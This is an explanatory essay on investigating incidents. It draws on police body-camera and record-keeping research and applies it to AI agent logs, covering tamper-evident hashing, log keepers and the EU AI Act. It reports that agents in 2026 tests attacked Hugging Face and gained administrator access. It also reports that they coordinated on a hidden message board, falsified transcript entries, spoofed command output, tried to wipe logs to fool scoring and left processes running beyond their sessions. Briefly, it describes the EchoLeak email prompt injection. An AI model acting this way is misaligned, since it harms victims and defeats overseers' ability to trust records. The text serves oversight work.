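A camera's position may mislead even a careful investigator. *Body camera footage leads to lower judgments of intent* (Turner, Caruso and colleagues, 2019) reports eight experiments with 2,119 people. Participants who watched an incident through a body-worn camera judged the wearer's actions to be less intentional than those who saw the same incident through a dashboard camera. The result held for both staged scenes and real police videos.

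The likely reason is that a body-worn camera points away from its wearer, so the viewer sees the person the officer is confronting but little of the officer. Courthouse News describes a follow-up in which the researchers made the wearer's arms and legs come into view regularly, and the difference between the two kinds of camera disappeared. Across all 26 videos in the experiments, the share of time the actor spent on screen predicted how intentional the action seemed, but the number of times the actor appeared did not. *Look there!*, a later study of viewpoint, also found that people who watched body-camera footage saw officers' actions as less intentional.

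This could matter a lot in a police case, because the department holds the footage most favorable to its own officer. A bystander's video of the same shooting might lead the same investigator to judge the officer more harshly. Neither viewpoint is the correct one, so it makes sense to collect both.

Playback speed also affects judgement. In *Slow Motion Increased Perceived Intent*, Converse, Caruso and Burns (2016) showed 1,610 people either surveillance footage of a real murder or violent collisions in professional football. Those who watched in slow motion were more likely to see the act as deliberate, partly because they felt the person had more time to think. In a version where participants voted on a verdict, described by Medical Xpress (2016), those who saw the murder in slow motion were more likely to vote for a first-degree murder conviction than those who saw it at normal speed.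 People who watched both versions were still just under twice as likely to do so as those who saw only the normal-speed footage.

Simple corrections reduced the bias but did not remove it. MindBlog's *Slow motion increases perceived intent* (2016) describes four further experiments, with 2,737 people, that confirmed this for showing viewers both speeds. The researchers also reminded viewers how much time had really passed. Chicago Booth's *Slow-Motion Video Makes Juries More Likely to Convict* reports that slow-motion viewers knew the true figure but still felt that the actor had had longer to act. This distortion is serious for a police shooting, where the legal test is what a reasonable officer would have perceived in a second or two. Slow motion is still useful for establishing the order of events, such as whether a hand moved before the shot.

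Viewers can also disagree when they watch the same video at the same speed. In *Scott v. Harris* (2007), the US Supreme Court considered a police officer who ended a high-speed chase by ramming the fleeing driver's car, leaving the driver paralysed. The court concluded from a police car's video of the chase that no reasonable juror could find the officer's use of deadly force unjustified, but one justice who watched the same video dissented. The court put the video online so that people could see for themselves.

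For *Whose Eyes Are You Going to Believe?* (2009), Kahan, Hoffman and Braman showed the video to 1,350 Americans. Most agreed with the court. Black viewers, people on low incomes and people who called themselves liberals or Democrats were more likely to side with the driver, and the researchers attributed much of the disagreement to differing views of authority and equality.

The viewers mostly agreed on what had happened but disagreed about how dangerous the driver was, how much of the blame he bore and whether the police should have let him go. A sharper picture would not have settled these judgements. Kahan and colleagues thought the decision might be defensible, but they objected to the court's insistence that only one reasonable view of the facts existed, because this dismissed a large and identifiable part of the public as unreasonable.

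### What carries over to AI agents

The findings on deterrence are the least useful for AI. Ariel and colleagues attribute the Rialto result to people's tendency to behave better when watched, which they link to self-awareness and fear of being caught. A model may have no equivalent tendency. In the 2026 incidents, agents attacked outside systems even though the developers kept transcripts of them. There were no unrecorded agents for comparison, so this is not a fair test of deterrence. But some of OpenAI's agents falsified commands in their own transcripts, which suggests that a model can take account of the record without behaving better.

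A developer could run a much cleaner trial than any police department could. It could give an agent the same difficult task thousands of times and, in a randomly chosen half of the runs, tell it that a reviewer would read the transcript. Each run starts with no memory of the others, so the spillover that complicated the police trials would not arise unless the agents could communicate. The result might hold only for that model, because its successor would be trained differently. The developer should also check whether the notice reduced misconduct or only led the model to hide it better, just as a fall in complaints may not mean that officers are behaving better.

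If a system automatically records who dismissed an alert and why, a company's employee on duty might think harder before dismissing one. Given the results from Washington, though, the effect would probably be small.

The studies of complaints apply better to AI investigations because they concern how investigators use a record, and investigators need much the same things from a record in policing and AI. A recording helps most when it starts automatically, when somebody reviews it and when the findings have consequences. The evidence for these conditions is uneven, and the trials only weakly support automatic recording. But automatic recording also has a practical justification, since a person who decides when to record also decides what an investigator can see. The software that runs an AI agent can normally store the transcript without the agent deciding to, although records can still go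 missing.

Review is the harder condition for AI companies to meet. New York's board collected 7,530 pieces of footage in 2024, and Khalid described reviewing it as meticulous and time-consuming. Anthropic had far more to search, and nobody there noticed the January break-in for about seven months. Companies may do more good by spending money on reading the records they already have than on recording even more detail.

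None of these studies varied what happened to officers after a finding, so the argument for consequences is mostly common sense. Police Professional's *Do body cameras change police behaviour?*, a commentary on Australian policing, warns that the benefits of cameras are at risk if departments neither check whether officers record nor punish those who fail to. An AI company can retrain a model, restrict its access or stop the test, although it cannot usefully punish the model. If it does none of these, even an excellent transcript will not make future victims safer.

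The experiments on interpretation also apply to AI transcripts, with some adjustment. Like a body-worn camera, a transcript records events from the actor's side, while a log like Hugging Face's records them from the victim's. Someone who reads pages of a model's reasoning may come to sympathise with it. Turner's results do not settle whether this happens, because the wearer of a body camera seems less responsible when out of sight, and a transcript shows the agent in full view. An experiment could give one group of readers the victim's log and another the transcript of the same attack, then ask both groups how deliberate the attack was.

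Reading a transcript is also rather like watching a video in slow motion, because an investigator may spend an hour studying what an agent decided in a few seconds. A single damning sentence, such as Mythos 5's objection to publishing its malicious package, looks more deliberate when a report quotes it alone than when it appears among thousands of lines. The comparison is imperfect, because a model that writes out an objection before acting did produce that objection, however quickly. Investigators should still read the whole run before deciding how much one sentence matters, and publish enough of the surrounding text for others to judge.

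People who read the same transcript will sometimes disagree, as viewers of the car chase did. Anthropic judged its models more harshly in September than in July, partly because of new tests, but also because it took a more critical view of reasoning that had been in the transcripts from the start. A company could ask several people to read the transcript separately and write down their conclusions before comparing them. If they agree about the commands but disagree about whether the model should have known better, the company's report ought to include both views.

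These experiments all used human viewers, but at AI companies the first reviewer of a transcript is increasingly another model. A model may not share people's biases about viewpoint or speed, and it may have others. Investigators can easily test for this by giving the reviewing model different versions of the same transcript, such as one with the agent's stated reasons removed, and checking whether its verdict changes.

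## How records go missing or become unreliable

An incomplete record can mislead even a careful reviewer. Records can fail at several stages. Sometimes nobody records the event, or the recording covers only part of it. Later, someone may lose the record, alter it or refuse to hand it over. Officials may also have a good record of an event but leave it out of their statistics or put it in the wrong category. An investigator has to work out which of these happened because they need different fixes, and a better camera won't stop a department from deleting footage.

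### Encounters without video

Officers usually have to switch their cameras on, and auditors in several American cities have measured how often they fail to. The Atlanta City Auditor's Office compared about 740,000 dispatched calls with the videos on file (*Performance Audit*, 2025). The NYC Comptroller looked for video of roughly 12,000 emergency dispatches (*NYPD Does Not Comply with FOIL Obligations for Body Worn Camera Footage*, 2025). Philadelphia's Citizens Police Oversight Commission (2025) checked a single police district. The Los Angeles police inspector general reviewed 53 serious incidents, including 33 shootings by officers (HeySoCal, *Nearly 20% of LAPD bodycam usage 'inconsistent' with policy*).

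| Audit | No video | Recording started late or ended early |
|---|---|---|
| Atlanta, 2018 | 67% of dispatched calls | More than half of cases |
| Atlanta, 2025 | 12% of dispatched calls | 21% of sampled videos |
| New York, 2025 | 36% of emergency dispatches | 18% of videos |
| Philadelphia (one district), 2025 | – | 39% of videos |
| Los Angeles, 2021 | 7 of 53 serious incidents | 19.5% of officers started late |

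The auditors counted different things, so the table is not a ranking of the cities. The New York figure is also ambiguous because the police department could not find the files. Officers may never have recorded those encounters, or somebody may have lost or mislabelled the videos. An outsider who asks for footage and gets none usually can't tell which of these happened.

Equipment probably explains much of Atlanta's improvement. Since 2018 the department has given cameras to all its zones and programs, and the new models have longer battery life and can start automatically. The Los Angeles result is more worrying, although the numbers are small. In seven of the department's most serious cases, there was no video because officers had not switched their cameras on. The Los Angeles Times' *22% of LAPD officers failed to promptly activate body cameras* (2021) reports that nearly a quarter of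 the 262 officers the inspector general reviewed activated their cameras late or not at all.

Supervisors are supposed to catch such failures, but the records of their checks are often missing too. New York sergeants must review five randomly chosen videos a month, but the department could not produce the paperwork for 87 of the 165 months the comptroller requested. In Atlanta, more than 30% of supervisors' review forms were missing.

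An AI agent's transcript starts automatically, but it records the agent's own commands, and a command can start a program that keeps running by itself. METR traced one message on the OpenAI agents' message board to such a program, which posted it about three and a half hours after the last entry in the agent's transcript. The transcript showed the agent starting the program but not what the program did afterwards. METR suspects that the agent was still running when the message was posted, in which case the end of its transcript is also missing.

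### Gaps within a record

A video that starts late may omit how the encounter began, which an administrative inquiry needs to know to judge whether the officer escalated it. Philadelphia requires officers who stop recording early to explain why on camera, but they did so in only 2 of the 33 videos that ended early. Missing footage also hampers civilian oversight. Newsday reports that officers in Suffolk County, New York, failed to activate their cameras in 83 of the incidents that the county's human rights commission reviewed in a year. When video or sound was missing, the commission could not agree with internal affairs' findings that complaints were unsubstantiated.

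METR's transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct these with the time and computing power available. An agent sometimes learned the real time while it worked, for instance by checking its computer's clock. METR used these moments as fixed points and estimated the other times by assuming that the actions between them were evenly spaced.

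To test the method, METR hid about 139,000 known times, one at a time, and estimated each from its neighbours. Half the estimates were within about 12 seconds, and 99.8% were within five minutes. The test somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, because known times tend to cluster. Where they were sparse, estimates could be off by hours, and the worst was off by about nine hours. For an attack that lasted days, the estimates are good enough to put the main events in order. They may not show which of two agents tried something first, since the order of actions is certain only within a single transcript.

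Most of the transcripts were also missing a little activity. When an agent's working environment crashed and reset, the latest part of its transcript disappeared, along with the agent's memory of it. One agent found its own messages on the board and noted in its reasoning that it could not remember sending them. Other transcripts seem to end too soon. Many agents from two separate batches stopped at the same point early on 12 July, and METR does not know why.

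The agents also communicated in places that the main dataset did not cover. They left messages elsewhere in OpenAI's internal software store and exchanged files through an outside service and Hugging Face datasets. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages that passed through the store. METR thinks the other channels carried a small minority of the relevant traffic, but it did not examine the 95% figure closely.

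### Lost and altered records

Police departments lose records through neglect as well as misconduct. In 2018 auditors found that Atlanta officers had deleted videos without authority, according to the Associated Press' *Atlanta police often failed to use body cameras* (2018). WSB-TV reports that videos were also disappearing before the 180-day minimum storage period ended, and that the department now keeps footage for five years. Late filing can be nearly as bad as deletion, because an investigator may conclude that a video not yet uploaded does not exist. WMAR reports that 73 Baltimore officers uploaded 8,014 videos in 2020 between 2 and 166 days after recording them.

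OpenAI lost part of the record while repairing its systems. On 6 July, after agents gained administrator access to the software store, OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the store. OpenAI says this erased all the messages that agents had left on an earlier board. METR saw only one transcript from before that date, in which an agent discovers that others are already leaving messages. OpenAI assured METR that nothing critical to the attack was missing, but METR could not check this against the erased messages. Replacing a compromised system is sensible, but copying it first would preserve the evidence.

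Alteration is harder to detect than loss, because the record still looks complete. Most of the police examples involve edited copies, which leave the original intact. Police in Raleigh, North Carolina, said a man they killed in January 2022 was high on drugs and had threatened them with a knife. They released an edited video that supported this account. After public pressure, they released the full video and a toxicology report. An attorney who works with victims' families told ProPublica, a nonprofit news organisation, that these showed something very different.

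In the OpenAI case, the original records may be unreliable. About 7% of the transcripts contained some falsified entries. Those found were small-scale and easy to spot, but METR could not rule out subtler ones. By 19 July, agents had also gained administrator access to the system that held the message board, so they could have deleted or changed messages before OpenAI copied it on 20 July. METR found agents trying to do this in earlier transcripts but none succeeding. It thinks significant tampering is unlikely, but it had no transcripts from the days when the agents were most able to tamper.

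### Measuring what is missing

METR's tracing check found the exact action behind 93 of 100 random board messages and a probable author for six more. Those 99 messages came from agents whose transcripts METR held, so it had nearly all the relevant transcripts. However, about 7% of what those agents did on the board was missing from their transcripts or impossible to locate. The 95% confidence interval is about 95% to almost 100% for the share of messages from agents whose transcripts METR held, and 86% to 97% for the share of actions it could find. METR puts the first share at "well over 95%", which is slightly more confident than the sample alone justifies, and the second at a bit over 90%. A separate calculation suggested that resets had erased 3–4% of the agents' activity, which is consistent with the tracing results.

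A small sample can be almost useless for estimating how many records are missing. METR's first check traced only 3 of 15 messages about the attack, so the true share of traceable messages could have been anywhere from 4% to 48%. OpenAI's repeat with about 300 messages narrowed the range to roughly 20–30%. If an investigator traces every item in a random sample of *n*, the share of all items that can't be traced is probably below 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Tracing all 300 messages in a sample that size would therefore put the untraceable share below 1%.

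The method counts messages, so an agent that posted constantly affects the result far more than one that posted once, and an agent that never posted does not affect it at all. It also misses an action if someone deletes both the transcript record and the matching message on the board. New York's comptroller used a similar method, starting from emergency dispatches and looking for the matching videos. That check would miss a street stop that an officer initiated if nobody logged it as a dispatch.

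### Footage and crash data that organisations withheld

Even when a complete record exists, the organisation that holds it may not release it. ProPublica examined 101 killings by American police in June 2022 and confirmed that body-camera footage existed for 79 of them. More than a year later, the authorities or the victims' families had released it in only 33. When ProPublica requested the rest, agencies refused or did not reply in 26 cases and offered the video for a fee in 14. One Florida county's fee was nearly $16,000. Six departments eventually provided the footage free.

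New York's police department promised in 2020 to publish footage of serious incidents within 30 days. By late 2023, it had released video of 64 of the 380 such incidents and had met its deadline twice. It cited privacy, the law and its own policies, which can be legitimate reasons. But the NYC Comptroller found that between 2020 and 2024, people won 344 of 355 appeals against the department's handling of their requests for footage. This suggests that the department refused too readily, though not that 97% of all refusals were wrong, since people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. In March 2026, the city announced a new policy with the same 30-day deadline, according to *New NYPD Body Camera Policy Establishes 30-Day Deadline to Release Footage* (2026).

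Releasing only part of a record can also mislead. In 2017 New York officers shot Miguel Richards, who was holding a small knife in his bedroom. The department published a compilation from four officers' cameras, and the police commissioner praised their restraint. ProPublica reports that the compilation stopped just as the officers fired, and left out the following minutes and the video from other units that had responded.

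ProPublica found that police departments have also frequently withheld footage from the civilian investigators who are supposed to oversee them. The New York City Department of Investigation's *Report Examines Use of NYPD's Body-Worn Camera Footage* (2021) recommended giving the city's civilian complaint board direct access to the police video system, so that the board would not have to depend on the police for recordings.

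A 2023 crash shows how much depends on a company's records when a machine is driving. On 2 October, a driverless car operated by Cruise, a division of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco. The car did not detect that she was trapped underneath, and it dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over to the side of the road. This second movement revealed the most about the software. Cruise's report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator, described the accident but left out the second movement and the dragging, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*.

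Cruise agreed to pay the regulator $1.5 million for failing to report the crash fully (Chapman, 2024, *NHTSA*). Federal prosecutors then charged the company with providing a false record to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation. Cruise admitted this and agreed to pay $500,000 under a deferred prosecution agreement, which lets a company avoid trial if it keeps to the terms (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). Courthouse News Service reports that prosecutors attributed the fairly light penalty partly to the company's prompt internal investigation and later cooperation.

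The evidence in *Benavides v. Tesla* is harder to interpret. In April 2019 a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. According to the plaintiffs, the car sent crash data to Tesla within minutes and then deleted its own copy. Tesla said for years that it did not have the data. After an expert for the plaintiffs recovered evidence of the upload from the car's computer, Tesla found the data on its servers. Its lawyers said the company had been clumsy but had not concealed the data. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami held Tesla one-third responsible for the crash but did not decide why the data had been missing.

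### Deaths that the statistics missed

Some records become unreliable only when officials add them up. The US government's main death statistics come from death certificates, and they count a police killing only if the certificate gives police action as the underlying cause. *Fatal police violence by race and state in the USA, 1980–2019* (2021), published in *The Lancet*, compared these statistics with three lists that journalists and nonprofits had compiled from news reports and public records. The researchers treated the *Guardian*'s list as the standard and estimated how much each of the other sources differed from it.

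Researchers estimated that police violence killed about 30,800 people between 1980 and 2018 and that the official statistics missed 17,100 of them, or 55.5%. The unofficial lists they used went back only to 2005, so the estimates for earlier decades depend on assumptions about how underreporting varied over time. They also assumed that the *Guardian* had found every death. If it missed some, the official undercount is larger than they estimated.

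To examine how such misclassification happens, Maryland's attorney general's office commissioned an audit of deaths in custody that the state medical examiner had handled between 2003 and 2019. The audit covered 87 deaths that occurred during or soon after physical restraint. Three outside pathologists reviewed each death, at first without knowing the person's race or the original ruling. All three called the death a homicide in 36 cases, and two of the three did in five more, according to the Maryland Office of the Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Announces Findings of Independent Audit* (2025).

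The medical examiner had classified 34 of those 41 deaths as undetermined, five as accidents and two as natural. An "undetermined" ruling has consequences because, unlike a homicide ruling, it does not alert prosecutors that they may need to investigate. A homicide ruling means that another person's deliberate act caused the death, not that anyone committed a crime. The auditors also found that photographs were missing and that some case files lacked body-camera footage even though it was available.

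The organisers deliberately chose restraint deaths from a pool of more than 1,300, so these results do not show that half of all the rulings were wrong. By July 2026 the medical examiner's office had not changed any of the 41 rulings, according to the Maryland Office of the Attorney General's *Office of the Attorney General Announces Process for Notifying Families* (2026). Some counties have had trouble finding complete files for older cases, according to the Attorney General's *First Annual Report on OCME Audit Case Reviews* (2025).

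Less serious force can go uncounted too. New York officers must file a report whenever they use force. The city comptroller sampled incidents in which the civilian complaint board had substantiated excessive force and found that 4 of the 17 that required a report did not have one. The body-camera trials relied on this kind of data.

AI incidents are even easier to miss. Anthropic had the transcript of its January break-in for about seven months before anyone counted it. Its first explanation of the other three could have led someone compiling statistics to record them as faulty test equipment instead of model behaviour. The *Lancet* researchers could correct the official figures because reporters had independently noticed the deaths. But the two organisations that Anthropic first reached about Claude's attacks hadn't noticed anything, so a list compiled from victims' reports would have omitted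 those attacks.

### Telling concealment from poor design

A gap in a record rarely shows whether somebody meant to create it. The 31 Philadelphia videos that ended early without an explanation could reflect forgetfulness or a deliberate choice. Proof of intent usually has to come from other evidence. Cruise admitted its intent. In Memphis, footage of officers fatally beating Tyre Nichols in 2023 showed that some of them had taken off their cameras. METR had unusually direct evidence, because the agents discussed in their chains of thought wiping their own logs to fool the test's scoring system.

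Records can also be lost as an unintended result of deliberate tampering. Resets caused some of the gaps in METR's transcripts, and there is weak evidence that some of those resets were a side effect of the agents' attempts to tamper. An investigator who classed every reset as a technical fault might miss this, but the evidence falls well short of showing that they were all sabotage.

An investigator has to plan for both random and deliberate losses of records because they distort the findings differently. Random losses mostly make the findings less certain, and a larger sample or a second source can help. Deliberate losses remove the most damaging material, so a record that is 99% complete may still lack the most important entry. Better log design can prevent many accidental gaps, but guarding against concealment also requires a copy that the organisation and its agents could not have changed.

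Investigators can look for concealment by comparing how often records are missing in different kinds of cases. If a department lacks video for 30% of the violent arrests that led to complaints but only 10% of those that did not, the difference needs explaining. It would not prove concealment, because people may complain more readily when they know no video exists. Investigators could then check whether particular officers account for most of the missing video.

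In American federal courts, when a party loses electronic evidence that it should have preserved, a judge can tell the jury to assume the evidence was unfavourable only if the party meant to deprive its opponent of it. Intent is hard to prove, so a careless organisation, or a dishonest one that leaves no trace of its motives, may escape that penalty. Internal affairs in Suffolk County's police department has agreed to treat an officer's failure to activate a camera as an allegation in its own right, so investigators can act on it even if they never learn why the camera was off. AI companies could similarly treat an unexplained gap in a transcript as an incident that someone has to investigate.

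## What an AI log must hold and who should keep it

To judge whether a record is incomplete, an investigator must know what it should contain. Police departments have a rough standard, because their rules list the encounters that officers must film. AI developers have no agreed equivalent, but the five questions of an inquiry suggest a minimum.

| What the log should hold | Question it mainly answers |
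|---|---|
| The exact model version, its settings and an identifier for the run | Who or what did it |
| Instructions from the developer, the user and anyone else | Whether it was permissible |
| The chain of thought | Why |
| Every tool call and its result, each with its time | What happened |
| The agent's permissions and the logins it used | Whether it was permissible; who did it |
| Links to other agents, including the messages they exchanged | Who did it; why |
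| Human approvals, alerts and decisions to dismiss them | Whether it was permissible; what should change |
| The safeguards that were active | What should change |
| Later changes to the model, its software or its access | What should change |

The settings include the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses its words. An investigator who reruns the model at a different temperature is testing a slightly different agent from the one under investigation.

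OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack gives practical reasons for several other items. On 19 July, agents running on a third model regained administrator access to the company's software store. This model was from the same family as Astra, then OpenAI's next model, but had different post-training, the stage that shapes much of a model's behaviour. If the log had recorded only the family name, investigators would not have known which model's training to examine. OpenAI had also given many agents the same login for the software store, so investigators could not tell them apart by login alone. A separate login for each run would have made it much easier to work out which agent did what.

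The log must record which safeguards were on. The tests ran without the filters, standing instructions and automatic reviewer that OpenAI uses in its products, and an investigator who did not know this might conclude that customers faced the same danger. In later experiments, OpenAI found that adding ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software could reduce agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure in the same test more than a hundredfold. Because OpenAI ran those experiments itself and the result makes its products look safer, an outsider should repeat them, using the log to reproduce the same safeguard settings.

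The log should cover staff decisions too. When a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, the staff who responded worked out that agents were using the software store as an improvised message board. More than a week later, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the board. They might have found out sooner from a shared record of each alert, what the responders found, and who decided to carry on.

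### Three kinds of cause

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, by Carson Ezell, Xavier Roberts-Gaal and Alan Chan, gives a more detailed scheme. It borrows from aviation accident investigation, which traces a crash from the pilot's mistake back to the conditions and management behind it. The paper divides the causes of an agent's failure into three groups.

- **System factors** stay the same wherever the agent works. They include its training data, the feedback and methods that shaped it, its standing instructions, and the scaffolding, which is the software that feeds text to the model and carries out its tool calls.
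- **Contextual factors** belong to the particular job, such as a vague task, a faulty tool or a web page containing false information.
- **Cognitive errors** are flaws in what the agent did with all this. It may overlook something, misunderstand it, choose badly or carry out a good choice badly.

Cognitive errors come last in the chain and arise from the other two. Ezell and colleagues use the term only for visible flaws in an agent's behaviour and do not assume that models think as people do.

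They try the scheme on EchoLeak, a weakness that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data, without the user doing anything. The system factor was scaffolding that failed to catch the malicious text going in or the confidential data coming out. The contextual factor was an inbox to which any stranger could add text. The cognitive error is uncertain, because Copilot may have mistaken the hidden commands for the user's, or it may have recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. Microsoft would need a different repair for each error. The public evidence isn't enough to tell which one occurred, but Copilot's chain of thought might be.

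Investigators need different evidence for different causes. Records about tools help mainly with context, and training documents help mainly with system factors. Within the activity log, only the reasoning, the actions and their details, such as times and identifiers, are relevant to all three groups of causes. This is a good reason to keep the chain of thought even though it can mislead.

Ezell and colleagues also separate what a company should put in every incident report from what it should keep in case an investigator asks.

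| | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Redacted logs, or the parts that are not sensitive | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, with times and anonymised user identifiers |
| System | Exact version, settings that are not sensitive, links to public documents | Training details, test results, a list of changes for each version, and secure access to the model |
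| Tools | Name, version, what the tool can do and what access it needs | What the agent did with it, what came back, how the agent got access, errors, and the tool's state before, during and after |

The state of the tool an agent used is easy to forget. If an agent buys the wrong thing, for example, its own log may show only that it pressed the button, and investigators would need the contents of the shopping cart to explain the purchase.

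The scheme has no separate category for links between agents or for staff decisions, and the events of July 2026 are a strong reason to add both. "Cognitive error" is also an awkward name for what OpenAI's agents did, since many recognised that the attack was out of scope and still joined in. The definition covers this because it includes pursuing an undesirable task, but a reader could easily take "error" to mean an accident.

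*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper co-written by two of the three researchers, discussed labels that identify an agent to those it deals with, monitoring while the agent works, and activity logs. A label might link to an "agent card" that lists the underlying model, the agent's permissions and the people responsible for it. Labels might have let Hugging Face know from the start whose agents it was fighting, although an agent that can break into a company can probably also remove a label. The 2024 paper presented these measures as options and called for more study. The 2025 framework is more useful to an investigator because it connects each item in a log to the causes that item can help test.

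### Making changes to a log detectable

Even a complete log is of little use if somebody can change it undetected. A tamper-evident log makes changes detectable, though it does not prevent them. It relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns a text of any length into a short number called its hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and a good function gives a different hash if the text changes even slightly.

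The logging software uses a hash function *H* to compute each hash *h*ₙ from the new entry *e*ₙ and the previous hash *h*ₙ₋₁: *h*ₙ = *H*(*e*ₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁).

As an example, the log of the furniture shop's agent, which deleted 3,000 customer accounts, could use a toy hash function that anyone can check by hand. The function multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the number of accounts in the new entry, divides by 97 and keeps the remainder. The first entry has no previous hash, so the function uses zero.

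| Entry | Sum before dividing by 97 | Original hash | Correct hash if entry 2 is changed to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Found 3,000 matching accounts | 7 × 0 + 3,000 = 3,000 | 90 | 90 |
| 2. Deleted 3,000 accounts | 7 × 90 + 3,000 = 3,630 | 41 | 78 |
| 3. Reported 3,000 deletions | 7 × 41 + 3,000 = 3,287 | 86 | 54 |

Suppose an employee later changes the second entry to 30 deletions. An investigator who repeats the calculation gets a hash of 78 for that entry, but the log still has 41. If the employee replaces the 41 with 78, the third entry's hash no longer matches, because it should now be 54 and the log has 86. To hide the change, the employee would have to recompute the second entry's hash and every hash after it.

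The toy function has only 97 possible results, so a forger could quickly find a false entry with the right hash. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which takes the whole entry as input, including its timestamp, and has about 10⁷⁷ possible results. Nobody is known to have found two different texts with the same SHA-256 hash.

An employee who controls the whole log can still recompute all the hashes. The new chain of 90, 78 and 54 is consistent, and the only sign of the change is that the last hash is now 54 instead of 86, so someone outside the company needs a copy of the original. The company could send its latest hash to a regulator or an auditor every few minutes. A hash reveals practically nothing about a long entry, and adding a random number to short entries stops anyone from guessing them, so the company gives away no secrets. It could still rewrite anything added since it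 last sent a hash, so it has to send them often.

METR could not rule out that agents had changed old messages before OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July. If OpenAI had lodged hashes of the board each day, METR could have checked whether the messages from the attack were still the same.

An intact hash chain does not prove that an entry was true when the software wrote it. In one transcript that METR examined, an agent appears to run a command that should have printed "REAL". The recorded output is "SPOOFTEST", which came from a hidden command that a background process had run instead. A hash chain would have preserved this false output, and it also cannot reveal an action that nobody logged.

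OpenAI writes that none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors, which seems to contradict METR's finding of falsified entries. Both statements could be true if OpenAI means that no agent altered a log after it was stored. Either way, the recorder should run on a separate machine that the agent cannot reach, and it should accept new entries without allowing old ones to be deleted. Sending each entry there immediately would also preserve the minutes of activity that transcripts lost when an agent's working environment crashed.

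### Who should keep the record

Four kinds of organisation could hold a log, and each is well placed to record different things.

| Keeper | What it records best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer of the model | Reasoning, model version, training | Often has the most to lose from the findings |
| The firm that deploys the agent | Instructions, permissions, human approvals | May never receive the full reasoning, and may be liable itself |
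| The provider of a tool or service | Requests that reached it and what they did | Has only its own part of the story |
| An independent holder | Copies of whatever the others send | Depends on them to send everything, and attracts thieves |

Chan and colleagues similarly point out that a deployer's log is better for understanding how a tool affected the agent's behaviour, while a tool provider's log is better for understanding what the tool itself did to the world.

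An independent body that keeps the logs can stop a developer from rewriting them later, but it cannot tell whether the developer sent everything. A single archive of every company's agent logs would also be a very valuable target for spies. It makes more sense for the independent body to hold the hashes of all logs and full copies of only the riskiest runs. The developer could encrypt those copies and leave the key with a third party, so that the independent body could not read them alone.

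A second record, made separately by someone else, gives better protection. Anyone who wants to hide an action then has to alter both records so that they match, but usually controls only one.

Identifying OpenAI's agents depended on comparing OpenAI's findings with Hugging Face's. The first clue, described in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), was that Hugging Face had already cancelled the stolen credentials OpenAI asked about. That showed only that the two companies could be investigating the same attack. Coincidence became hard to believe when Hugging Face reported that its own investigation had also turned up the network name of OpenAI's software store and an account with an outside storage service that OpenAI had found its agents using.

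Hugging Face also had a record from a third place, a machine that a customer was renting from a cloud provider and that the agents had taken over. According to the company's timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), Hugging Face retrieved logs that the agents had left on this machine while it was fighting off the attack. It recovered about 17,600 actions and matched them with its own platform's logs. The agents had encrypted much of what they sent, and Hugging Face deciphered most of it with an AI model that it could run itself.

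Comparing the separate accounts raises questions that reading either one alone would not. Hugging Face's reconstruction begins at 02:28 UTC on 9 July. In OpenAI's chronology, agents first managed to run code on the rented machine at 08:30 that morning. The earlier entries may be failed attempts, or ordinary submissions to a machine meant for testing code, but an investigator would want to check. The accounts also differ on motive. Hugging Face had only the agents' actions to go on and inferred that they wanted to steal test solutions. METR doubted this after reading the agents' reasoning. The victim's record was good evidence of what the agents did but weaker evidence of why they did it.

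Investigators with two logs can roughly estimate how many actions are missing from both. Suppose the developer's log contains 900 actions against a victim, the victim's log contains 800, and 720 appear in both. The developer's log then contains 90% of the actions in the victim's log. If it also contains 90% of all the actions, there were about 1,000 in total. The two logs together contain 980 different actions, so about 20 are missing from both. The estimate will be too low if the same cause tends to keep an action out of both logs, such as an agent hiding its traces on both systems.

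### What European law requires

The EU AI Act's duties to log, retain and preserve records apply mainly to high-risk systems, a legal category that includes AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require both the company that provides the system and the organisation that uses it to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. Authorities can ask for these logs. The provider must also keep the system's technical documentation for ten years after putting the system on the market.

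The Act sets detailed requirements for log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. These logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The Act does not list reasoning or tool calls, so a company could probably comply with a log that does not show why a system acted as it did.

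Article 73 requires the provider to investigate a serious incident. The provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, but it does not have to wait for their permission. The article does not expressly require the provider to keep a copy of the original system.

None of this is fully in force. Companies expected the high-risk rules to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them a few days before that date. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) identifies the amending law as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July, and National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that it took effect on 27 July. According to Leaseurope, which represents the European leasing industry, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028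 to AI built into other products. The preservation duty in Article 73 concerns the same systems, so in practice it will probably be delayed too. But the amendment also expanded the enforcement role of the EU's AI Office, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes.

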